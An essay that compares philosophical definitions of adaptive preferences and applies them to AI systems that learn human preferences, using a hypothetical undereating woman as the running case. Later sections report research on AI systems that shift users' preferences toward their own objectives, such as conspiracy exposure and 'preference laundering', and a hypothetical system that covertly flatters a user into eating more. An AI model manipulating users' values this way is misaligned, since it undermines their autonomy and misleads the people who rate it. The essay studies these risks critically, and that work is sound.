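The table applies the main definitions to four people, one of them at two points in his life. Davus appears first as a slave who is proud to serve and believes his master's lie, then as a man who has been free for ten years and would go back. Clare and Agnes fast until their health suffers, and Agnes's longing for food faded without her noticing. The blind woman lost her sight through illness, has a good education and a job, and has decided after careful thought that she would refuse a safe cure. "Keeps" means the definition gives no reason to discount the preference.

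| Definition | Davus as a slave | Davus after ten free years | Clare | Agnes | Blind woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious adaptation (Elster) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Discounts | Keeps |
| Covert influence (Colburn) | Discounts | Keeps, if he knows how he came to want it | Keeps | Depends on whether her reasons survive learning the cause | Keeps |
| Reflective endorsement (Frankfurt, Bruckner) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
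| Injustice (Enoch) | Discounts | Discounts, unless he has sound motives for endorsing it | Keeps | Discounts, if her poverty was unjust | Keeps |
| Live and valuable alternatives (Terlazzo) | Discounts | Keeps | Keeps | Discounts | Keeps |
| Central capabilities (Nussbaum) | Discounts | Discounts | Keeps, while she can eat and leave | Keeps, while she can eat and leave | Keeps, on the current list |
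| Flourishing, conditions and likely change (Khader) | Discounts | Keeps | Keeps | Discounts, until she would clearly keep it in better conditions | Keeps |
| No experience of the capability (Begon, for justice) | Discounts | Keeps | Keeps | Discounts | Keeps |
| Harm to flourishing alone | Discounts | Discounts | Discounts | Discounts | Depends on whether blindness counts as harm |

Some of these verdicts only restate the definition. Nussbaum gives no weight to Davus's wish to go back because freedom is on her list, and someone who doubts the list learns nothing new from that. On the reflective endorsement view, his preference as a slave counts because he endorses it. Critics find this implausible, but defenders already hold that endorsement is enough. The example of the wife trained in stages is a better objection because it gives a reason to think endorsement can come from the same source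 as the defect. The verdict that Clare's fasting is bad for her also follows directly from a standard of health. It becomes objectionable only if someone infers from it that she can't judge for herself.

A verdict counts against a definition when it conflicts with the reason for adopting the definition. Elster worries that necessity, rather than people themselves, has shaped what they want. That worry applies to Davus as a slave at least as much as to Agnes, but Elster's definition picks out only her. Terlazzo's treatment of the two nuns has a smaller problem of the same kind. If choosing for yourself requires having known alternatives, it is at least awkward that Clare's ignorance of hunger doesn't count.

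The clearest example is Nussbaum's older list, which implied that the blind woman couldn't flourish even if she had the friendships, work, play and control over her life that the rest of the list describes. Someone who accepted all of Nussbaum's other standards therefore had a good reason to reject that conclusion, and Nussbaum changed the list.

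## Whether adaptation is itself the defect

Each of the main definitions discounts a preference only if limited options shaped it and it also meets a further condition, such as having an unjust history or harming the person's health. Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues in effect that only the further condition matters. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but he claims that if the undereating woman's preference is problematic, the reason can't be that it is adaptive.

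Philosophers who think that preferences matter for morality, justice or a person's good often adjust their theories to make an exception for adaptive ones. If Dorsey is right, they have picked out the wrong class of preferences.

### Dorsey's dilemma

A feature of adaptive preferences can explain why they are problematic only if that feature is a defect. But it would then also be a defect in preferences that never adapted, so adaptation isn't what makes adaptive preferences problematic.

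Elster thought the fox's preference was defective because it formed without the fox's awareness. But a man might pick up a taste for jazz from a friend he admires, without noticing that admiration is the cause. He could always listen to whatever he liked, so he hasn't adapted to anything. If forming unawares makes a preference defective, his taste for jazz is defective too. Most people would say it isn't, and if they are right, Elster hasn't yet explained what is wrong with the fox's preference. Enoch thinks the taste for jazz is fine, because causes that people aren't aware of shape many of their preferences, perhaps all, and he sees nothing irrational in that.

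Explanations that appeal to content have the opposite problem. If the undereating woman's preference is problematic because it damages her health, so is the preference of a rich man who neglects his diabetes because he finds the injections tedious, though no shortage led him to it. The runner who came to prefer swimming after her knees gave out has adapted and is healthy. Harm may explain what is wrong with going hungry, but it does so whether or not anyone has adapted. Nussbaum can easily accept this, since she does not filter preferences by how they arose. Khader does consider how they arose, but mainly to find people whom institutions should help.

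Enoch's appeal to injustice doesn't make adaptation itself the defect either. When a gang brainwashes a bigot into tolerance, his new preference is compromised even though the gang took away no option he wanted. And a fox robbed by Aesop adapts in the same way as a fox who can't reach the grapes, yet Enoch finds an autonomy deficit only in the robbed one. He and Dorsey therefore largely agree that adaptation doesn't in itself undermine autonomy.

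A theory of well-being shouldn't mention adaptation if adaptation is bad only when it leads to something else, just as a definition of lung disease doesn't mention cigarettes. One might object that the dilemma would also make smoking irrelevant to lung damage, since asbestos damages the lungs too. The objection is right that a cause can explain a harm even if other things cause the same harm, but this doesn't show that the theory should mention the cause.

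A health worker can still use adaptation as a warning sign. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 preferences are seriously defective, and that 60 of those 100 are adaptive, as are 270 of the 900 sound ones. A worker who learns that a preference is adaptive should raise her estimate of the probability that it is defective from 10% to about 18% (60 out of 330). With these invented figures, adaptation gives her a reason to ask more questions, but she would be wrong to discount all 330 adaptive preferences, because 270 of them are sound.

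Some philosophers may want to keep the exception because they fear that a theory of well-being based on people's attitudes needs it. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it doesn't. Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because she has some favourable attitude toward them. Many of them count only the attitudes she would have in ideal conditions, partly to deal with oppression. Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace adaptive attitudes, and that subjectivism without idealization can explain why a person's well-being isn't limited to satisfying her adaptive attitudes. One possible explanation is that she also has other attitudes. The undereating woman may want to go hungry and also want to live to see her grandchildren. More food would serve the second wish, so the theory can count it as good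 for her in that respect without disqualifying the first.

### Women who would choose better if they could

Baber attacks the concept from another side. She thinks most of the standard examples contain no adapted preference at all. Since she defines a preference as a disposition to choose, it always concerns at least two options. A woman may therefore get something she prefers and still be badly off, because she preferred it only to something worse. Baber sets out three such rankings:

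| | The fox | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Grapes, no frustration | A better job, no frustration | A home, no beatings |
| Middle | No grapes, no frustration | Her current job, no frustration | A home, occasional beatings |
| Worst | No grapes, frustration | Her current job, frustration | No beatings, no home |

Each of them believes that the best option is unavailable and settles for the middle one. By giving up his longing, the fox rises from the bottom of his ranking to the middle. He would rise further if someone handed him the grapes. Baber compares this to her own dieting. She has stopped craving bread and cheese, but she would be better off still if she could eat them without gaining weight. If well-being were only the absence of unsatisfied cravings, getting rid of a craving would be as good as satisfying it. Her theory explains why it isn't, and so gives a government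 a reason to improve Jayamma's job even if Jayamma has stopped wishing for a better one.

The rankings also change how one reads Nussbaum's interviews. Nussbaum thought Jayamma had no sense that her low pay was wrong. Baber calls this highly speculative and says that Nussbaum never discussed rights or personhood with Jayamma. Jayamma had seen what happened to other women in her position and reasonably concluded that her own chances were no better. Vasanti made a similar forecast, but she was wrong. Her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left as soon as she knew she had somewhere to go.

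The evidence is better in some cases than in others. Vasanti left when she could, and the village women in Andhra Pradesh pressed for clean water once they thought they might get it. Jayamma's story doesn't include an offer of a better job, so Baber is guessing when she says that Jayamma would readily accept one. The guess is sensible, and probably better than assuming she wouldn't.

Elster and Baber both expect the fox to jump if the grapes come within reach. Elster thinks this shows that his desire was unstable, since it faded and then came back, while Baber thinks it shows that his preference never changed, since he was disposed to jump all along. Nothing the fox does could settle this, because they disagree about what a preference is.

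Baber's reading fails if a fully informed woman, who would face no penalty for eating her share, still gives it away. Baber allows that some women may know about other ways of life and still prefer a code that subordinates them. She also holds that people are better off getting what they prefer, and that satisfied preferences are the only thing valuable in itself. She must therefore say that this woman is better off hungry than fed. She also can't object to how the preference arose, and even suggests that the fox's self-deception may be a better strategy than Elster's deliberate character planning, because it takes less effort.

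If Baber insisted that any woman who refuses enough food must be missing some information, no refusal could show that a preference had changed, yet she accepts that the Stockholm hostages' preferences did change. If she is right that adaptation is merely rare, the concept is still useful, but an aid agency should assume that poor women want what other people want until they turn it down. Her theory gives no reason to discount the preferences of the few who do, so anyone who wants to discount those preferences needs to find a defect that she doesn't recognize.

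### The wrong kind of reason

Enoch argues that adaptation itself is defective because the preference changes in response to the wrong kind of reason. He means adaptation in a strict sense, where the option that was second best comes to rank first.

He draws on Derek Parfit's distinction between object-given and state-given reasons. An object-given reason for wanting something is about the thing wanted, such as the fact that philosophers earn a better living than composers. A state-given reason is about having the desire. Someone might have a reason to stop wanting to compose because the desire makes her miserable, but her misery isn't evidence about whether composing is worthwhile. Similarly, if a millionaire offers a man a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, the man has some reason to believe it if he can, but no evidence that it is true.

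The teenager who gave up composing has the same kind of reason to rank philosophy above music. Her prospects have changed, but neither career has become more or less desirable. Enoch concludes that her new ranking is "pro tanto" irrational, meaning that it is irrational in one respect, even if other considerations favour having it. The fox's wishful belief that the grapes are sour is irrational in the same way.

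Adapting may still be wise. Enoch thinks that people who keep pursuing what they can't have are often clearly irrational, and that learning to want the best available option, even if it is bad, can be a way to survive oppression. Someone designing human psychology might have good reason to include a disposition to adapt. Irrationality also doesn't imply blame. The teenager could perhaps have lived with the thought that composing would have been better, but a woman in a polygamous marriage might find it unbearable to see her marriage as oppressive.

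Dorsey could raise his dilemma again, since the man who takes the millionaire's money has the same defect and hasn't adapted to anything. But the dilemma is weaker here. People can adapt without suffering injustice or harming their health, whereas on Enoch's view they can't adapt, in his sense, without some irrationality. Adaptation would then be enough to produce the defect, although other things can produce it too.

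It is less certain that this is always enough. Enoch admits that philosophers dispute whether all state-given reasons are of the wrong kind, and he rests his case on many paradigm examples. He also allows that some preferences may rationally change for no reason, as when he stopped loving quinoa salad. If that is fine, it is hard to see what is irrational about going off quinoa because the shop stopped selling it. The swimmer's case is different. She started swimming because of her bad knees, but then found out what it is like, which gave her ordinary reasons to prefer it. The charge of irrationality is most convincing where someone changes her judgement of what an option is worth without learning anything new about it.

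Seena Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to Dorsey, describes the mistake more precisely. People compare options by judging them against particular criteria and then reaching an overall judgement. Eftekhari thinks the overall judgement can properly take account of what is feasible, but that it is a mistake to let feasibility change the criteria.

Suppose a woman choosing between an economical car and one with a more elegant interior ranks fuel economy first because she has a long commute. If the economical car becomes unavailable, she may sensibly buy the other one. But if she also decides that fuel economy never mattered much, she has made an error, because her commute is as long as before. It is also an error to keep a criterion but quietly change what it means, as the man with the dull job did when he came to mean less by "interesting".

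This account helps people examine their own preferences by asking whether anything besides availability has changed. It doesn't answer Dorsey completely, because the same sort of error can occur without adaptation. A flattering salesman, for example, could also have persuaded the woman to care less about fuel. Someone can also adapt without making the error, because Eftekhari uses "adaptation" more broadly than Enoch does. The account explains why some adaptive preferences are irrational, but other preferences can involve the same mistake in reasoning.

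### Irrational preferences that are still one's own

These arguments would justify discounting adapted preferences much more widely if irrationality removed autonomy, but Enoch denies that it does. He argues that a preference shaped by the wrong kind of reason may be as much the person's own, and as much part of her attempt to shape her life, as any other. He says this follows from almost every account of autonomy he surveys, except possibly those that judge a preference by its content. One such account is Superson's, which treats a woman's irrational desire for her own oppression as not really hers.

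His claim seems right. A nurse who can't afford a car might hate her long bus ride, decide that hating it is spoiling her evenings, and over some months train herself to like the bus so much that she would turn down a car. Her reason was of the wrong kind because it concerned the hating and not the bus, but the decision was entirely hers. Conversely, elders who want a girl's share of the food might teach her that hunger purifies the soul. She then prefers small meals for a merit she believes they have, which is the right kind of reason for a preference even though the belief is false. But injustice shaped her preference, so by Enoch's criterion she has an autonomy deficit.

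In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella says that Elster made autonomy a condition of rational preference and that most later writers have followed him. According to Costella, they do so because they confuse a preference's rationality with its contribution to a person's well-being.

A concept of adaptation that picks out this kind of irrationality would be worth keeping for understanding how people reason or helping a friend think clearly, but it is much less useful to a government. On Enoch's diagnosis, the teenager's preference for philosophy is as irrational as the undereating woman's preference for hunger, yet nobody thinks an official should override the teenager's choice of degree.

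### Preferences worth having and worth preventing

The arguments so far concern what is wrong with a preference that someone already has. In her article on whether adaptive preferences must be bad for us, Terlazzo separates that question from whether it would have been better never to acquire the preference. She uses L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, which teaches someone what she couldn't have learned in any other way and changes what she cares about. If such an experience gives someone an adaptive preference, the life she now prefers may be better for her than the alternatives would now be. But she may still have been better off having a different experience and becoming someone else.

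Suppose that at ten Marta can either stay at home and learn to run a large household, or go to school and train as a surveyor. The numbers show how good each adult life would be for her after each upbringing:

| | Runs a household | Works as a surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Brought up at home | 7 | 4 |
| Sent to school | 3 | 9 |

If Marta's parents keep her at home, then at forty a life running a household is worth 7 to her and retraining as a surveyor is worth 4. Someone who pushed her into surveying for her own good would make her life worse. But when she was ten, the best life open to her was worth 9, and she could have reached it through school. Her preference for domestic life can therefore be good for her at forty and still have been worth preventing, because the two judgements compare the options she had at different ages.

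The difficult step is comparing the 9 with the 7. They measure how well two different women would live, with different concerns, and each would probably prefer her own life. The comparison is hard to make on Baber's theory, which ranks outcomes only by one person's preferences. If some goods don't depend on preference, one could argue that the surveyor has more of them, but would then need to defend a list of those goods. The argument is also more persuasive about careers and family life than about hunger, because growing up in a role can change what a woman finds worth doing but not how much food her body needs.

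Dorsey could accept all this, since parents with every option open to them might push a boy into the violin, with the same results. But there can be reason to prevent adaptive preferences even if they have no defect unique to them. A school board that wants girls to have better lives needs to know only that too few options tend to produce preferences like Marta's, and that it can provide more. It can act on this without showing that grown women with those preferences are irrational, or that their preferences aren't their own.

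## Applying the definitions in a system that learns human preferences

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want or value from their choices, statements or feedback. Recommender systems do this when they predict what a user will click on, and language models do it when they learn from people's ratings of their answers. If people have adapted their preferences to having very little, a system that satisfies those preferences may help keep them deprived.

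Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues against building AI to follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, partly because those preferences adapt. Citing Sen, Gabriel warns that such a system could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination". Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people's circumstances may stop them from acting on their values. Neither Gabriel nor Li says which adapted preferences a system should discount. The philosophical definitions provide criteria for this, but the philosophers who proposed them mostly had in mind a friend, an official or an aid worker, who can find out things that a log of choices doesn't contain.

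### How a system infers a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model of choice in this field, called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, but sometimes slip. When there are two options, the probability that someone chooses the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*D*)),

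where *D* is how much more she values the first option and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she hardly ever slips. The system observes her choices and works backwards to *D*.

Researchers apply the same model to statements and ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the program predicts people will prefer.

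The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours systems that stay uncertain about what people want. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises these probabilities as the two interact.

### Ninety-five small portions

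Suppose a meal-planning system records that a woman takes the smaller of two portions at 95 of 100 meals. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model fits this record if the smaller portion is worth about 2.94 units more to her, all things considered. Two quite different stories produce that number:

- **Adapted:** she values the smaller portion itself 2.94 units more, and would do so even if nobody penalized her for eating.
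- **Bargaining under threat:** she values the larger portion 1 unit more, but expects a punishment that would cost her 3.94 units if she took it.

She might also be choosing at random. To apply Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed choices if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

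| Explanation | Initial probability | Probability of 95 small portions in 100 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 36% | 0.18 | 40% |
| Bargaining under threat | 54% | 0.18 | 60% |
| Choosing at random | 10% | about 6 × 10⁻²³ | about 0% |

The meals rule out random choice, but they don't help distinguish adaptation from threat. The odds of adaptation against threat were 36 to 54, or 2 to 3, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.18/0.18, which is 1, so they stay the same. Ten thousand more meals at the same table wouldn't change them. Ratings might not help either, if her husband can see them.

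This is a version of a familiar problem in AI. Gabriel reports that Andrew Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. That hypothesis is far-fetched, but a woman might realistically eat little because she is afraid.

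Observing one meal at a clinic, where she is confident that nobody will tell her family, would help distinguish the two explanations. If she has adapted, the probability that she still takes the smaller portion is 95%. If she was bargaining under threat, it drops to 27%. If she takes the larger portion, the probability that she has adapted falls from 40% to about 4%, and if she takes the smaller one, it rises to about 70%. The test works only if she trusts the clinic, because otherwise both explanations again predict the same choice.

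Even a perfect test of this kind couldn't distinguish her from Clare, the nun who gave up a comfortable life, because Clare would also take the smaller portion at the clinic. Choices can reveal what someone prefers, but the philosophical dispute is about how much authority that preference has.

### Turning a definition into a weight

One can write discounting as a weight between 0 and 1 on each preference that the system has inferred. The score of an option *a* is then

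*S*(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*),

where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the option satisfies preference *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that preference. A weight of 1 is normal and a weight of 0 means the system ignores the preference. This formula is only a device for comparing the philosophical definitions, and the AI researchers above don't propose it.

Suppose the woman's preference for eating less than the men favours the smaller portion by 5 points, and her wish to stay well enough to look after her children favours the larger one by 3. If both preferences count at full weight, the system chooses the smaller portion. If the weight on her preference for eating less falls below 0.6, it chooses the larger one. But if that preference were the only one the system had inferred, a weight of 0 would make it score feeding her and starving her equally. So a system that discounts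 a preference also needs either other preferences or a standard of what is good for her.

Now suppose the clinic meal and other evidence have shown that she really does prefer the smaller portion. The definitions differ in what else the system would have to know and in what it should then do:

| Definition | What the system needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious adaptation or covert influence (Elster, Colburn) | How she came to want less food, and how much of this she was aware of | Lowers the weight if the process was hidden from her, but not if she knowingly trained herself |
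| Reflective endorsement (Frankfurt, Bruckner) | What she thinks of her preference on reflection | Keeps the weight at 1 if she approves |
| Injustice (Enoch) | The history of the preference and a standard of what she was entitled to | Lowers the weight more if the injustice was graver or did more to shape the preference |
| Live and valuable alternatives (Terlazzo) | Which good options she could seriously imagine taking when the preference formed | Lowers the weight if she had none, and tries to widen her options |
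| Central capabilities (Nussbaum) | A list of capabilities and a threshold for each | Ignores the preference when deciding how much food to make available to her, and follows it when she decides what to eat |
| Flourishing, conditions and likely change (Khader) | A rough idea of flourishing, facts about her circumstances, and a conversation with her | Treats the preference as suspect for now, and works out with her what to do |

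Under Nussbaum's definition, the same preference gets a weight of 0 for one decision and 1 for another. A system that used her definition therefore couldn't give each preference a single weight, and would have to know which decision it was making.

If the woman is instead bargaining under threat, she needs someone to remove the threat, and lowering the weight is the wrong response. A system that treated her preference as adaptive and served her the larger portion in front of her family would get her punished. The punishment would leave her 2.94 units worse off, by her own ranking, than the smaller portion did.

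The same weight can also reflect either the system's uncertainty about a preference or a partial defect in the preference itself. Suppose the system is 70% sure that her preference is defective, and that a defective preference should get a weight of 0.2. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. Enoch might also arrive at 0.44 for a woman whose history he knew completely, if injustice had partly shaped what she wants. The system's 0.44 mostly measures its ignorance, so a conversation might move it to 0.2 or to 1, whereas Enoch has nothing more to find out.

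Definitions that depend on history demand the most of a system, which would need to know about the woman's childhood, her marriage and her private reasons. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers the motives behind people's behaviour from their everyday use of computers. The paper acknowledges that others could use such a system for surveillance or persuasion, that its suggestions may be paternalistic, and that people may dislike how much it can work out about them. For a woman whose family controls what she eats, a file explaining why she eats so little could be dangerous. Enoch's criterion would also require a standard of justice, which the system can't safely learn from her neighbours if the same customs shaped their sense of what women are owed.

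### Predicting what she would endorse

Reflective endorsement looks easier because the system could ask her, though a system with millions of users might predict her answer instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI could model people as reasoners with limited time and knowledge, and infer what they would want if they thought harder. They present this as a partial solution. It doesn't settle what to do when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones.

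A prediction that a woman would approve is good evidence only if the system would probably have predicted otherwise for a woman who wouldn't. Suppose the system predicts approval for 90% of the women who would approve, but also for 60% of those who wouldn't, because its training data contain many polite answers. If there was a 50% chance that a given woman would approve, a prediction of approval raises it only to 60%. Running the simulation a thousand times won't help if every run has the same bias.

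To check how reliable the predictions are, developers would have to compare them with the answers of people who had actually reflected, ideally people in similar circumstances. But few women like her may have had the chance to reflect. Without their answers, a language model might predict whatever a good wife in her society is supposed to say, or what an educated foreigner would say in her place.

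Accurate predictions of what a person would approve of would be enough for a philosopher who counts hypothetical approval, but not for Khader. She wants the woman to help decide what flourishing means and what should change, and a system can predict the woman's views without involving her in those decisions.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) says that models may sometimes need to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. Concentrating on such conflicts within a person would help a smoker who has said that he wants to quit, but not a woman whose long-term goal is itself to be a wife who comes last.

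Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes instead that machines should learn which ways of changing their preferences people find acceptable. Someone might welcome the changes that come from travelling or exploring many moral traditions, without knowing in advance what they will be. A system could ask the woman whether she would like to spend some time in a household that shares its food equally. The question is sensible and leaves her free to draw her own conclusion. But if she refuses because she was brought up to believe that decent women don't look into other ways of living, her refusal comes from the same upbringing as her preference for small meals.

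### Who would write the list

A system that uses a substantive definition needs much less private information. It needs evidence that the woman is badly underweight, but not her reasons for eating so little. Gabriel sees much merit in aligning AI with people's objective interests, because people disagree less about the value of health, nutrition and education than about which ends are rational. Gabriel also thinks this approach is incomplete, since it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or what anyone has a right to do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) builds a framework for AI directly on Nussbaum's version of the capability approach.

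Weighting preferences by their content has some precedent. In slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposes to "zero out" preferences based on sadism, pride or envy, and separately lists adaptive preferences as a complication. But ignoring a sadist's preferences protects other people, much as Nussbaum protects women when she ignores men's wish that women own no property. The woman's preference is about her own dinner, so ignoring it needs some other justification.

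*Positive Alignment* raises the question of who should specify the values that a system promotes, and mentions developers, companies that deploy the system, institutions, users and communities. Jaggar worried that Nussbaum interpreted other people's views herself and could dismiss their disagreement as adaptive. There is more reason to worry about a list of values inside a commercial product, because it might affect people in a hundred countries, most of whom will never see it.

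Li recommends involving the affected groups and describes a 2024 study in which Bergman and colleagues worked with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. The rules these groups discussed differed from those the developers had written. Li also notes that participation takes work, which communities with weaker institutions may be less able to do.

Another difficulty is that the participants' own preferences may have adapted. Begon's rule about experience suggests a way to handle this. Women who had never had enough to eat could add something to the list that the developers had overlooked, but their contentment with small meals couldn't remove nutrition from it.

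The list would also have to change over time. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) warns that methods aimed at a fixed set of preferences could lock in today's values as social norms change, and proposes a process for updating AI systems. Lists of goods carry the same risk. If developers had built Nussbaum's older list into a product, the product might have kept treating blind people as unable to flourish long after she reworded the list.

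### Systems that change what they measure

The system affects the woman as well as observing her. According to *Human Compatible*, a machine might deliberately change someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. It treats a person's preferences as part of the situation the AI acts on, so the AI's actions can change how the person will rate later actions. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps, it will always choose to expose him, because even three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

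A system that maximizes a woman's satisfaction with her dinner could get her more food or get her used to less. Suppose it gradually shrinks the portion it labels as normal until she prefers small meals because she thinks everyone eats that way. On Colburn's definition this is covert influence, because she would stop believing this about other people if she found out why the label had changed. If the system told her what it was doing and she came to like small meals anyway, the influence wouldn't be covert, though it might still have wronged her.

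Elster's distinctions fit this case less well. The change in what she wants doesn't look like manipulation in his sense, since it could have happened without anyone at the company intending it. It happened because it raised a score, whereas the fox's preferences changed because of his own frustration.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a similar process "preference laundering". A system gradually shifts what users want toward its own objectives, and then appears to serve their wishes. Users' ratings may not expose this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations that could disempower users, for example by distorting their value judgements, received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual.

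Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can influence people, and find a serious flaw in each. Applied to the undereating woman, several of these flaws resemble problems with the philosophical definitions:

- If the system serves the preferences she has at the end, it can make her content with hunger and then count her contentment as success. This is the problem of deep oppression again.
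- If it serves the preferences she has at the start, it holds her to self-denial even if she later changes her mind.
- If it acts only when every set of preferences she might come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing, it may never act. She might, for instance, become someone who resents any attempt to feed her.
- If it serves one privileged set of preferences, its designers have to choose that set, which is a moral decision.

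The paper also shows that changing the story in an example while keeping the mathematics the same can make objectionable influence seem desirable. Enoch's two foxes illustrate why, since a model that records only the options and the changes in preference represents the robbed fox and the other fox identically.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change people's preferences and propose limits on those changes. One limit caps how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from the path they would have taken under some baseline, such as no intervention. Another requires that the preferences she ends up with not leave her too dissatisfied with what has happened.

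The cap would protect the woman from the shrinking portions. But she would have stayed hungry without the system, so the cap also limits how far the system may help her escape hunger. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, and that intervening may then be necessary to preserve their agency. They leave open which changes would count as improvements. Enoch and Khader would give different answers, since Enoch would look for an injustice and Khader would look at whether the woman was flourishing.

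Good motives don't make hidden influence acceptable either. A system that discounted her self-denial might flatter her each time she took a second helping, until she liked eating more. Her new preference would be better for her, but she would be like Enoch's bigot, whom a gang brainwashed into tolerance.

### Correcting facts and questioning values

Kanwal and Tran add that a system shouldn't worsen the factual errors behind someone's preferences, and may help to correct them. They don't extend this to moral disagreements. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, makes a similar distinction in its scoring. An assistant loses 7 points on one test for saying nothing about a user's factual error, and 3 points on another for subtly steering users away from their stated values, for example with counterarguments they didn't ask for.

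By these standards, an assistant should tell the woman if she is wrong to think her portions are enough to keep her healthy, but it shouldn't start arguing that a good wife may eat her fill. Khader's health worker goes further by asking the woman how going hungry fits with being well enough to raise her children, and that question may well lead her away from a value she has stated.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) offers one way to judge such questions. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince people for a given purpose, with Socratic dialogue, which it considers the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. On this view, it matters whether the assistant is open to either answer. If its developers reward it whenever the woman eats more, its questions are rhetoric, however gently it asks them. If it can also learn from her that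 going without is worth it to her, its questions are closer to what Khader has in mind.

### When to discount, when to ask and when to leave it to her

A system can make two serious mistakes about the woman. It can override a way of life that she has considered carefully, or it can treat her deprivation as something she has consented to. Suppose an action would do *g* units of good if her preference is defective and *h* units of harm if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is defective, the action is worth taking when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means when

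*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Making more food available to her may do only a little good, since she can leave it. If *g* is 5 and *h* is 1, the system should make the food available when *p* is above about 17%. Refusing to serve her a small portion might do more good, but would be a much greater imposition. If *g* is 20 and *h* is 30, *p* has to be above 60%. A system that thinks there is a 40% chance that her preference is defective should therefore offer her the food and still serve the small portion if she asks for it.

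The figures are invented, but they show why no single probability can determine when to discount a preference. They apply only if *g* already accounts for the loss of her sovereignty.

Developers will also probably notice when an assistant wrongly overrides a woman's preferences more often than when it wrongly treats her deprivation as consent. A woman who is overridden may complain or stop using the assistant, and the company will see this in its data, but one whose deprivation is treated as consent gets what she asked for and may rate the assistant highly. User feedback will therefore tend to correct interference more than neglect. To find neglect, developers would have to look for it, for example by checking whether satisfied users are malnourished.

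Lowering the weight on her preference changes only what the system infers from it. It adds no information about her and doesn't by itself authorize anyone to act against her wishes. Asking her can add information, because it might reveal that she is afraid or that she has thought about this for years. But if her husband can hear the question, it could get her into trouble, and she may not be able to answer honestly.

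A system can leave the decision to her and still give her preference no weight in some other decision. For example, a system that plans a village's food supply could ignore her request for less food when it calculates how much to send, but still let her choose what to eat, as Nussbaum would.

Some AI researchers reach a similar position from uncertainty about what people want, rather than from a theory of adaptation. Russell reports that in assistance games, a machine with no information about someone's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which expand what the person can do. Kanwal and Tran propose that systems protect people's future options more as confidence in those people's preferences falls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant helps people make hard choices in an informed way, without pretending to know which option is best. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI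 Economics* (2026) also asks whether people can refuse, leave, revise their aims and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices.

This approach depends on the system staying uncertain for as long as it should. If its designers never included the possibility that she was threatened, then after seeing her take a hundred small portions it would be nearly certain that she likes them, and it would have little reason to ask. The system also has to check whose options it is expanding. If it sends more food to the house but her husband decides who eats it, he has more choice than before and she may have none.
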